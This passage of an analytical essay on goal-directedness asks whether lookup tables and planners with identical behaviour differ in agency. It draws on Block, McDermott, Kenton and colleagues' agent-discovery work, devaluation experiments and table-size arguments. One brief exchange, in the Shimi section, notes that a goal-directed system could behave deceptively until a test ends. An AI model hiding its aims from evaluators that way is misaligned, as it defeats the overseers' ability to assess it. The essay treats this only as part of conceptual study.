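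If Ngo is right, nobody will ever use Shimi's principle to compare two general systems that think differently, but the principle could still be true. His objection also doesn't apply to small worlds. When there are only five possible corridors, the fifteen-row table and the planner behave the same way in all of them, and a programmer could write both in an afternoon.

The objection is stronger when we have seen only some of a system's behavior. Ngo compares the full AlphaGo with its value network playing without search. It would be difficult to tell from their moves that they work differently, but knowing this is very useful for predicting how they will play in positions nobody has observed. Shimi could accept this, since he already regarded internals as evidence about behavior. After further discussion, he came to think that his opponents also ultimately cared about behavior, but believed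 that one can't specify what matters in it without thinking about internals. He still disagreed, but now considered the question far less settled.

About a year after his first argument, Shimi published *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, in which he called his earlier ideas confused. He rejected behaviorism, which he described as the view that mental constructs are unnecessary and therefore don't exist. He also repeated that checking a system for goal-directedness probably requires knowledge of its structure. He mainly kept the research priority of clarifying the range of behaviors that goal-directed systems can show. He argued that even a purely structural definition would have to pick out structures that produce certain behavior, but acknowledged that formalizing the range of behaviors might be impossible or intractable.

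One commenter asked about deception, since a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it was physically capable of. Shimi replied that the system must eventually behave in a goal-directed way to accomplish its goal. This is plausible if the measure covers all of the system's behavior, but a test may end before the system behaves that way.

### Block's machine

The best-known argument for looking inside a system is about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

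Block argues against a definition inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. On this definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of messages. Block worded it to be as hard to refute as possible. He wrote "capacity" rather than "disposition" so that people who are paralyzed or pretending to be stupid still count as intelligent. He also granted that someone could define "sensible" without circularity.

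Block then described a machine that satisfies the definition. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough to type in an hour. In his example, a huge team of programmers finds every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party's replies are sensible, and records them all on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. In another version, the programmers store a single reply to each thing the judge could say at each point, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.

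Block concludes that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who appears to be a chess genius until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and relaying each one's moves to the other.

The objection is to the machine's elementary processing, not to the source of its answers. Block says in a footnote that a machine that came together by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't matter in the corridor whether a table's rows came from a planner or from coin tosses.

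Block also doesn't require intelligent beings to think as we do. If Martians behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. His doctrine requires only that at least one kind of processing be excluded. Applied to goals, it would allow systems to pursue them without a planner's search, as long as they did something richer than retrieval. He admits that he can't say much about what this richness is.

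Block states psychologism for systems that are exactly alike in actual and potential behavior, but his machine only has to give sensible answers for an hour. In the corridor's terms, this is a single environment with an enormous number of possible histories. That is enough for his purpose, because he is attacking the claim that a certain capacity *suffices* for intelligence, and one unintelligent machine with that capacity refutes it. Shimi's principle is harder to refute this way, because a table with an hour's worth of replies doesn't match a person in every environment. A table for a robot's whole lifetime would come closer, and Block argues that one is possible in principle, since a being's senses could deliver only finitely many different inputs in a given time.

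Someone could also accept Block's verdict on intelligence and reject the same verdict on goals. Block appeals to our ordinary concept of intelligence, whereas Shimi wanted a concept that would help with prediction. Assuming that the machine aims to keep a conversation going might help us predict what it does, even if it doesn't think.

### Answers to Block

The machine would be far too large to build, and some defenders of the Turing test consider that a sufficient answer. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports a version of this reply from Copeland and Proudfoot. They argue that Turing never meant to define thinking. His claim that a machine that does well in the test thinks only had to be true in the actual world, where Block's machine doesn't exist. Block replies that he is attacking a conceptual claim, for which a logically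 possible machine is enough. He made the same point in an online comment as NedBlock (2010), where he agreed that the machine is impossible to build. These positions are compatible, because good conversation can be reliable evidence of thought in our world without being what thought consists of.

Dennett proposed instead to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step of a task multiplies the computation required. Block replies that Dennett is conceding the point, because the new definition puts a condition on internal processing. He also finds the condition ambiguous. Some variant of his machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but humans might fail it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

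Dennett might not have minded the first charge. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), a reply to John Searle rather than to Block, he accepts the label "behaviorist" only in a bland sense, in which behavior includes any internal process that observers can detect, even the behavior of one's RNA. He also thinks speed matters. If two machines ran the same program, one a million times slower than the other, only the faster might have a mind, because only it could guide a body through the world in time. In this broad sense, the corridor programs behave differently even in the original corridor, since one simulates ten moves and the other simulates none. A definition based on this sense of behavior could give them different scores, but it would no longer depend only on the policy.

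In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviorism. His argument requires the machine's linguistic behavior to differ from an intelligent person's in some way that matters. Block designed the machine so that its replies during an hour-long conversation would not reveal its lack of intelligence, so the difference would have to lie in something broader than whether those replies are sensible.

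McDermott (not the MacDermott of MEG) challenges the intuition that the table is obviously mindless. He supposes that an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha is possible and would have her mental states, leaving aside conscious experience. The model runs in a loop, in which it reads the judge's message, reacts, updates its knowledge and waits for the next message. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, often speed up loops by *unrolling* them, or writing out the repeated steps one after another. Since the conversation lasts only an hour, a compiler with unlimited resources could unroll the whole loop and simplify it into a vast set of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that". McDermott proves that the result is equivalent to Block's table. Every step of the conversion preserves what the program does, and he sees no plausible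 point at which its intelligence would disappear.

Suppose a compiler works out the corridor planner's first decision in advance and stores "right". The new program has the same policy but simulates two moves per run instead of ten. If the compiler then does the same for the second decision, the result is the three-row table, which simulates no moves.

The internal search disappeared in two steps, and we can see where each part of it went, but this doesn't tell us whether any goal-directedness disappeared with it. The compiler guarantees only that the policy stays the same, which settles the question only for someone who already thinks that goal-directedness depends on the policy alone. The small size of each step doesn't settle it either, because small changes can add up to a large one, as when a heap of sand is removed a grain at a time. McDermott concludes only that we can't dismiss out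 of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent, and his argument does show that "it only looks things up" doesn't prove otherwise.

The compiler also relies on the environment being fixed. It can reduce the planner to three rows only because the reward is always on cell 5. If the reward can be on any of the five cells, the compiler has to keep fifteen rows. Likewise, the unrolled Aunt Bertha contains no replies for the second hour, while the original model could continue the conversation.

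### Agency relative to a frame

Perhaps a system has no single correct amount of agency against which to judge a measure. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. They start from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice. For example, a stick might or might not count as part of the person using it, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that goal.

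Their example for adaptation is close to a lookup table. A fixed policy that maps each state to an action is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires the action for a given input to change. The fifteen-row table passes the first test, because its moves vary with the position of the reward, and fails the second. The planner gets the same results, because both tests depend only on inputs and outputs. Changing the frame in this way changes the verdict on both programs but doesn't distinguish between them.

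Whether a lookup table differs from a planner can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. If we include only the running table, the system does no search. If we also include the planner that filled in the rows, the larger system did search, but before the table ran. This may be why people disagree about whether a table made by a planner has a goal.

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument, without formally defining a frame or giving a proof. They call the choice of frame arbitrary but leave open which principles should guide it, and one candidate is Dennett's test of how well a description predicts or explains. So their view doesn't make all frames equally useful. It also applies to each system separately, so it doesn't depend on two systems matching in one environment or in all of them.

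Calculating MEG requires specifying the environment, the available actions and the utility function, so much of its frame is explicit. Relative to those choices, 1.39 is the right score for both corridor programs. Using that score to predict what the programs will do when the reward is on cell 1 means switching to a different frame without measuring again.

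## Testing with changed goals and rules

Shah's two tic-tac-toe players make the same moves under the normal rules. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* then reverses the winning condition, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. The minimax player takes the rules as an input, so it searches the new game and still plays optimally. The table player keeps making the moves that were best under the old rules, and almost anyone could beat it. For example, if it has two in a row and the third square is free, it completes the row and loses.

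According to Shah, we attribute goals to systems to predict what they will do in new circumstances. A system would then be goal-directed if, for some goal, we can predict its behavior in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. If we assume the goal is winning, we can predict the minimax player's moves in both games but the table player's moves in only one. We could predict the table player's moves under any rules by assuming its goal is to follow its own entries, but Shah would like to exclude such goals as weird and complicated, and admits to not knowing how to do this in theory.

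### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a formal definition. A system is an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in what its actions do. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

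Kenton and colleagues use the rock partly to object to Orseau and colleagues' method of comparing agents with devices. They think a method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake an accidentally optimal object for an agent. They also point out that such a method has little evidence to use when the behavior is very simple. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, no goal can describe its behavior more briefly than "it went right".

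Their own example involves only one such choice. A mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

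If the mouse chooses right, it can reach the right square and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip to the left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The total is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for choosing left. Now suppose that q changes to 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30 for choosing right and 0.70 for choosing left, so left becomes the better choice. If the mouse went right before the change and goes left afterwards, it has adapted its policy.

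The experimenter has to choose the change with some care, as we can see by trying a few others:

| p | q | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

Going right is still the best choice if both the ice and the cheese are reversed, or if q is lowered only to 0.6. In either case, a perfectly adaptive mouse behaves exactly like one that always goes right. Kenton and colleagues therefore require, as one condition for detecting a decision, that some available change would alter the best policy.

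### Two levels of change

Whether a change applies to one run or to all of them also matters. Kenton and colleagues distinguish *object-level variables*, which take a value in each run, from *mechanism variables*, which determine how each object-level variable depends on the others. The mouse's choice, its final position and its utility are object-level variables. The mechanism behind its position is the slipperiness p, and the mechanism behind its utility is the cheese probability q. The mechanism behind its choice is its decision rule, or policy.

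Picking up the mouse during one run and putting it on the left square changes an object-level variable. The ice is as slippery as before, so the mouse has no reason to choose differently next time. If someone instead changes how slippery the ice is in every run, a mouse that learns from earlier runs can detect the change and adjust. The experimenter waits for the learning to settle, then watches many more runs to infer the new decision rule. An agent appears in such experiments as a link between mechanisms, because changing p or q changes the decision rule.

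Two further experiments help to interpret that link. In one, the experimenter disconnects the mouse's position from its choice, so that it lands on a random square whatever it does. If the mouse had been choosing for the sake of the consequences, its decision rule should no longer depend on q. If the rule still depends on q, something other than the consequences must be driving it. In the other experiment, the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. The mouse should then stop adapting to the slipperiness of the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The method can therefore distinguish an agent's goals from what is only useful for reaching them.

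Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and the utilities those decisions serve, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms, and they must choose among equally good policies in a fixed order, because otherwise an arbitrary switch would look like a response. The corridor planner meets the second condition because it always goes right in a tie. MacDermott and colleagues mention two other drawbacks. Someone has to label each variable by hand as object-level or mechanism, and the method gives a yes or no, while MEG gives a degree.

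### The corridor after the reward moves

When the corridor's reward moves to cell 1 and both programs receive its new location, the planner's MEG for the new goal is 1.39. The three-row table's MEG is ln(4/3), or about 0.29, even though the table never reaches that goal.

The score is positive because MEG, in its usual unsigned form, also counts systematic failure. The table scores 0.29 because it misses the reward so reliably, like the mouse that always runs away from the cheese. In the signed version, the table scores −0.29 because it earns 0, while random moves earn ¼ on average.

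Moving the reward shows that the table isn't pursuing the reward, but it might still be pursuing cell 5. If we keep the old utility function, the table also scores 1.39 in the new corridor, because it still goes to cell 5 every time. A planner with cell 5 hard-coded as its goal would get the same scores as the table for both goals, even though it searches before each move.

An experimenter can tell that planner from the table by keeping the goal the same and changing what the actions do, which is the kind of change in Kenton and colleagues' definition. Suppose the controls are reversed, so that "left" moves one cell to the right and "right" moves one cell to the left. A planner with an updated world model chooses "left" twice and reaches cell 5, while the table chooses "right" twice and ends up on cell 1. For the goal of reaching cell 5, the planner scores 1.39 and the table scores 0.29.

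Experiments on human learning also use both kinds of change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants first see two sequences of three images, each leading to a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third images swapped. Finally, they choose between the two opening images, which they haven't seen since the swap. To choose well, they must combine what they remember about the start of each sequence with what they have just learned about its end. Researchers have traditionally taken success after either swap as a sign that people use a model of how one thing leads to another.

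### Passing from storage

The fifteen-row table passes every test that only moves the reward, because its input includes the reward's position. It fails when the controls are reversed, but a programmer can easily fix this by adding the state of the controls to the input and storing thirty rows. A programmer who knows every change an experimenter might make can always prepare the answers in advance, as long as the number of changes is finite. The table quickly becomes very long as new kinds of change are added, but in principle it can still pass the test.

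A program can also pass by storing predictions instead of actions. The *successor representation* stores, for each state, how often a system can expect to visit every other state later on. *Reward Bases* gives the formula

V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r.

Here r lists the reward in each state, and V lists each state's value, counting the rewards that will follow. T contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the current policy, so its successive powers show where the system is likely to be after one move, two moves and so on. The system stores M, the sum of these terms. If the rewards change, it can get the new values just by multiplying M by the new r, without simulating any route.

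A small version for the corridor could be built by having a program move at random and record where its runs end after each possible move. From cell 3, runs that begin with a left move end equally often on cell 1 and cell 3, while runs that begin with a right move end equally often on cell 3 and cell 5. When the reward moves to cell 1, going left is worth ½ and going right is worth 0, so the program goes left. In its records, another left move from cell 2 always leads to cell 1, so it goes left again and gets the reward without simulating any moves.

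This program is a borderline case for the definition of a planner. It compares actions by their predicted results, but it retrieves those predictions from its records instead of working them out by following sequences through the rules. The difference shows when the controls are reversed, because the records are then out of date and the program misses cell 5 until it has collected new ones.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* finds the same pattern in a learned successor representation, which can adapt to changed rewards but not to changed transitions between states. Since most evidence for model-based behavior in animals and people had come from changed rewards, much of it might be due to stored predictions like these. They can't explain all of it, though, because there is at least some evidence that animals also adapt to detours.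 Still, an experimenter who changes only the goal could easily overestimate how much search a system does.

### Failing with a planner

A planner fails the test if it has no information about the change, so in their example, Kenton and colleagues require that the mouse be *aware* that the cheese has moved, for instance through repeated trials. The test therefore detects whether information about a change reaches a system's policy, which can happen through either internal search or a lookup table with a column for the change.

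A system with a world model may observe a change in one part of its environment and still fail to update its policy elsewhere. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, using environments with two end points. At first, one end point gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2, so a system that learns well will head for the first from almost everywhere. Then the first reward drops to 1, and the system trains only in a small zone around that end point, which it can't leave until the run ends. It learns that the reward there has dropped, but it doesn't revisit the rest of the environment. To do well, it has to use its model to work out that it should now head for the second end point from everywhere outside the zone.

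PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep-learning systems that learn a world model, adapted poorly. In an earlier version of the test, from *The LoCA Regret* (2020), MuZero, which also plans with a learned model, did better than a method without a model but still fell well short of ideal adaptation.

Wan and colleagues compared three simple programs in a gridworld. All three learned a model of the environment and did about equally well before the reward dropped, but only one adapted. After each move, that program used its model to update the value of a randomly chosen square, so values across the grid gradually came to reflect the lower reward. The second program updated only the square it was on. Since it was confined to the zone, it never revised its values elsewhere. The third predicted two moves ahead, but its predictions were based on how it had moved before the change. The corridor program with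 stored predictions would have a similar problem if it had made its records while always going right. None of the recorded runs would end on cell 1, so the program would assign no value to a reward there.

Wan and colleagues also tested Sarsa(λ), which learns without a world model. After the change, it earned more than the two programs that had failed to adapt. It kept going to the first end point and collecting the reduced reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Anyone who ranked the programs by reward after the change would conclude that Sarsa(λ) planned better than two programs with world models.

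The earlier version of the test also measured how much extra training a system needed to recover once it could move through the whole environment again. Wan and colleagues dropped this measure because a system may recover quickly through better exploration or a better representation of its surroundings, neither of which requires a world model. They instead classify a method only as adaptive or not, and make no judgment if it never learned the original task properly.

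### Frozen policies and the processes that made them

Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it adapts, so the combination is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

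Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a policy to earn more reward. Most such policies stay fixed once training ends, even if the effects of actions later change, so by their account a learned policy is generally not an agent. The training process is an agent, however, because it would have produced a different policy in the changed environment. They concede that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they think it reflects the important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

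We can use this to test the history of the corridor table. If we move the reward to cell 1 and let the planner fill in the table again, the first move becomes left, so the process adapts. If someone filled in the original three rows by tossing coins, moving the reward doesn't affect the tosses, so that process doesn't adapt. Two identical tables can therefore get different verdicts, but only if the experimenter reruns the processes that produced them, because running the tables wouldn't reveal any difference. For the same reason, an adaptive training process doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will cope with a change after training.

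The verdict on frozen policies holds generally, but there are exceptions. The corridor planner's code never changes, yet it adapts because it receives the reward's position as an input. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested received each grid as text, so it could also head for a new goal without retraining. Whether such a policy has "changed" depends on how we describe it. If we count the reward's announced position as an observation, the planner's policy is always "go to the announced cell", and so is the fifteen-row table's. If we leave the announcement out of the description, both policies change from going right to going left. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of relativity, since in their framework whether something counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeler includes.

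Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had made a related argument about consciousness in *GAZP vs. GLUT*. The GLUT is a giant lookup table that contains a human brain's response to every possible input. A body controlled by this table would write philosophy papers about consciousness, although the table only retrieves entries. Yudkowsky thinks we should ask where such an improbable table came from. The obvious answer is that someone computed it from a specification of a human brain. In that case, a conscious process produced the papers, and the table only transmits them, just as a cellphone transmits what a caller says about consciousness.

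A philosopher might reply that someone picked the table at random from an enormous bin containing every possible table. Yudkowsky answers that if the choice wasn't just luck, whatever picked the right table is probably conscious. If it was pure luck, he thinks the table wouldn't be conscious.

The argument only partly applies to goals. It starts from a match between a table and a human brain that is too improbable to be a coincidence. Coin tosses would produce the three-row corridor table one time in eight, so its contents are weak evidence that anything with a goal produced it. The cellphone comparison also fits the corridor table badly. A person on the phone can respond to news, whereas this table is more like a recorded message. Once the planner has filled in the rows, they don't change if the reward later moves. The table's origin explains why it goes to cell 5, but predicting what it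 will do next also requires knowing that nothing will update it.

### Devalued food

Psychologists have long used a similar test, called *outcome devaluation*, to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions in animals. They think of a habit as a link between a stimulus and a response, much like a row in a lookup table. The animal sees the lever and presses it. A goal-directed action also depends on what outcome the animal expects and how much it currently wants that outcome. After training, the experimenter makes the outcome less attractive and checks whether the animal still works for it.

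In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type that didn't depend on pressing. The rats received the two foods on separate days in the first experiment and alternately within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the other food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever but delivered no food.

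In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats. The experimenters had to withhold the food during the test, because rats that received it could have learned directly that pressing had become unrewarding. The control rats had an aversion to a different food, and a later test confirmed that it was about as strong, so a new aversion alone can't explain the difference. A fixed link from lever to pressing can't explain it either, because both groups had the same training with the lever. The rats must have connected pressing with the particular food it produced.

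Animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but stop responding to it after extensive training, which *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* calls the classic devaluation effect. The usual interpretation is that an action starts out goal-directed and becomes a habit with repetition. In the corridor example, it is as if the planner's answers were gradually stored in a table.

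This has been much harder to show in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks and then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterward, but people with three days of training kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* later reported five failed attempts to produce habits through extended training, two of them with the same task. Two other teams also found no effect of extra training, but most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after a single day. These teams suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that more training makes no difference.

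Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat it right away, so they might have been saving it for later, or they might not have eaten enough to get tired of it. If so, their pressing was goal-directed and the experimenters had failed to change the goal. The test failed in the same way for the planner that nobody told about the moved reward.

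To make the change harder to miss, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that earned real money. After training, they told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of the 107 participants in the analysis, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. Both groups pressed much less for the picture that now lost money, and the extra training had no significant effect on how selectively they cut back. A statistical analysis classified 71 people as clearly adjusting and 36 as adjusting less. Those who clearly adjusted included 40 of the 52 people with three days of training but only 31 of the 55 with one day, the opposite of what would be expected if longer training made the presses habitual.

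People who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued picture as more pleasant, which suggests that some had missed or misunderstood the announcement. The correlation was modest, at 0.32, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance. They had also predicted a single group of goal-directed participants, not two. But when they reanalyzed the two earlier teams' data, people whose liking for the snack had fallen less were again more likely to keep pressing, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. They conclude that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits, and that experimenters should check whether devaluation worked for each person instead of relying on group averages.

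Changing the rule instead of the reward hasn't revealed the expected habits either. In the three experiments reported in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People who had trained for three days reduced their pressing as much as people who had trained less.

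## How large a table must be to match a planner

The corridor table grew from three rows to fifteen once the reward could move, and to thirty once the experimenter could also reverse the controls. In a slightly larger world, a plain table, which has a separate row for every input, would need more rows than any computer could store. If a system in that world behaves exactly like a planner but is too small to hold that many rows, we can conclude without looking inside that it isn't a plain table.

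### Counting the rows

In a square grid with n squares on each side, any square may be open or a wall, and the system and its goal may each be on any square. There are 2^(n²) possible wall layouts, n² positions and n² goals, so a plain table has 2^(n²) × n⁴ rows. A programmer could drop the roughly three quarters of rows in which the system or its goal is inside a wall, but that makes little difference to numbers this large.

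A planner can use breadth-first search instead. It labels the goal 0, then labels the open squares next to it 1, the unlabeled open squares next to those 2, and so on until it reaches the system's own square. The system then steps to a neighboring square with a lower label. The search checks each pair of adjacent squares at most twice, so it makes at most 4n(n − 1) checks on an n-by-n grid.

| Squares on each side | Rows in the table | Most checks in one search |
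|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 8 |
| 3 | 41,472 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 80 |
| 10 | 10³⁴ | 360 |
| 15 | 3 × 10⁷² | 840 |

Each entry is one of four moves and takes two bits to store, so the table for 5-by-5 grids is about 5 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. The table for 10-by-10 grids would fill about 3 × 10²¹ one-terabyte drives. The search program is perhaps a page of code, works for grids of any size, and needs memory for only one label per square.

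Nearly all of the table's size comes from covering different wall layouts. For a single layout, the 10-by-10 table has only 10,000 rows, or 100 if the goal is fixed too. The number of rows is therefore evidence about a system's mechanism only if someone tests the system on many layouts that its builder couldn't have prepared for. A robot that never leaves one building could easily use a table.

Tables grow even faster when the right action depends on everything the system has observed so far. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a *table-driven agent*, which has a row for every possible sequence of observations. With |P| possible observations at each step and a lifetime of T steps, the number of rows is

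|P| + |P|² + … + |P|^T.

For a system in the corridor that sees only its cell number, this gives 5 + 25 = 30 rows for two moves, although only three of those sequences can occur. For chess, Russell and Norvig put the table at 10¹⁵⁰ entries or more. In their example of a self-driving taxi with one camera, an hour of video at 640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second contains about 8 × 10¹¹ bits, so the number of different hours the taxi could see has about 240 billion digits. Their preferred model for AI is the five-line program that replaced the printed tables of square roots engineers used to carry.

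### What a one-minute conversation can rule out

Block's conversation machine is a table of this kind, and Shieber (2007) uses its size to defend the Turing test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. He grants that the machine is logically possible and unintelligent, so he amends the definition Block attacked to require the ability to reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block objected that conditions like this concern the inside of the machine, but Shieber argues that a judge can check them through conversation.

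His argument begins with sampling. One successful conversation proves little, because a machine might have stored just that one. But if the judge picks question sequences at random from all the possible ones and the machine handles more than 75% of a large sample, it can probably handle more than half of all possible sequences. If it could handle no more than half, the chance of it handling over 75% of k random sequences would be below e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

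So a machine that keeps passing can almost certainly handle most of the questions it was never asked, and if it works by memorization, it must have stored replies to them. Shieber then estimates how many bits the universe could store. He assumes that a bit needs a space at least 10⁻³⁵ meters across, the scale at which quantum theory predicts that space fluctuates strongly. That allows at most 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic meter. The part of the universe that can affect us is smaller than 10⁷⁹ cubic meters, so it can hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 670. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are more possible questions of 670 characters, or 140 words, than the universe could store replies to, and a question of that length takes less than a minute to ask at a normal speaking rate.

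The length of the necessary test barely depends on the assumptions. Allowing the machine to miss half the questions adds only one character. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the test would need about 800 words, which would still take under five minutes. Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case his tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. This limit lowers the estimate of the universe's capacity to about 10¹²⁰ bits.

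The judge's questions must be unpredictable, because a builder who knows them in advance needs to store only a few replies. Shieber compares this to a rigged product demonstration, which convinces only onlookers who don't know it is rigged. He claims only that Block's objection fails, and a machine that passes could still lack intelligence for some other reason.

We can try the same argument on grids. If the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, the table stops fitting into it at 26 by 26 squares, where one breadth-first search takes at most 2,600 checks. But drawing 1,000 of these grids at random and counting how often a system makes a best move would be a nearly worthless test. When half the squares are walls, the goal is usually cut off, so no move is worse than any other and a program that always goes right would pass. An experimenter would have to draw only from grids with a route to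 the goal, and preferably from those where obvious shortcuts fail.

*Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) argues against John Searle, who imagined a man answering messages in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. When critics said that the man and the book together might understand Chinese, Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and still not understand. Levesque makes each message a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the correct reply is their total. A book listing every total would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, because the twenty numbers have 200 digits between them. A book of realistic size has to build the total from smaller steps, such as looking up the sum of two single digits and carrying, and anyone who memorizes those steps has learned to add.

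Levesque then allows the man a memory aid containing the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10²⁰ entries. The man must still combine those sums to add up twenty numbers, so he is still doing addition, only in base ten billion. This argument is convincing for addition, but adding doesn't involve predicting the results of actions and comparing them. The impossible table can be replaced by a small table and a rule for using it, without any search.

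### Universal plans

AI researchers argued about giant tables in the late 1980s for a more practical reason. They wanted robots to cope with surprises. A classical planner produces a sequence of actions that may be useless if something unexpected happens. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed having the planner prepare for every situation beforehand. His robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over. Whatever the baby does, the robot finds the new situation in its *universal plan* and takes the action given there. Schoppers presented this plan as a compact representation of every classical plan.

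In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that a universal plan could not be compact. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that a robot can carry out immediately, which excludes entries like "think about it and decide". If a robot has n sensors that each read yes or no, and every combination of readings can occur, the plan must cover 2ⁿ situations. He compared the number of such plans with the number of circuits that could hold them, using circuits built from gates that each combine two signals into one.

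With 20 sensors, for example, there are 1,048,576 situations. Even if the plan only decides whether to act, there are 2^1,048,576 possible plans. Ginsberg's formula allows at most about 2^24,000 different circuits with a thousand gates. Almost all of the plans therefore need circuits with roughly 30,000 gates or more, and that number grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

Ginsberg's example was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, had found a universal plan for this, but he had to give the robot special sensors for how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg thought this made the task too easy. He didn't object to preparing for all the likely contingencies, or to using approximate tables for things like walking and video games. He objected that such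 tables are inflexible where a robot could do better by thinking longer. For example, if a baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second, a robot that thinks longer might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom.

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied with Blockhead, a program that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently. It resembles Pengi, an earlier program by Chapman and Phil Agre that Ginsberg had criticized as an approximate universal plan. Chapman agreed that universal plans are computationally intractable, but he thought planning was too, because of the way both represent the world.

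A small program could handle all those arrangements. It would count how many letters are already in place from the start of the stack. If a wrong block is on top of them, it would move that block aside. Otherwise it would clear off anything above the next letter and then fetch that letter. These few instructions compute roughly what Nilsson's special sensors reported, and they cover every arrangement without a table row for any of them.

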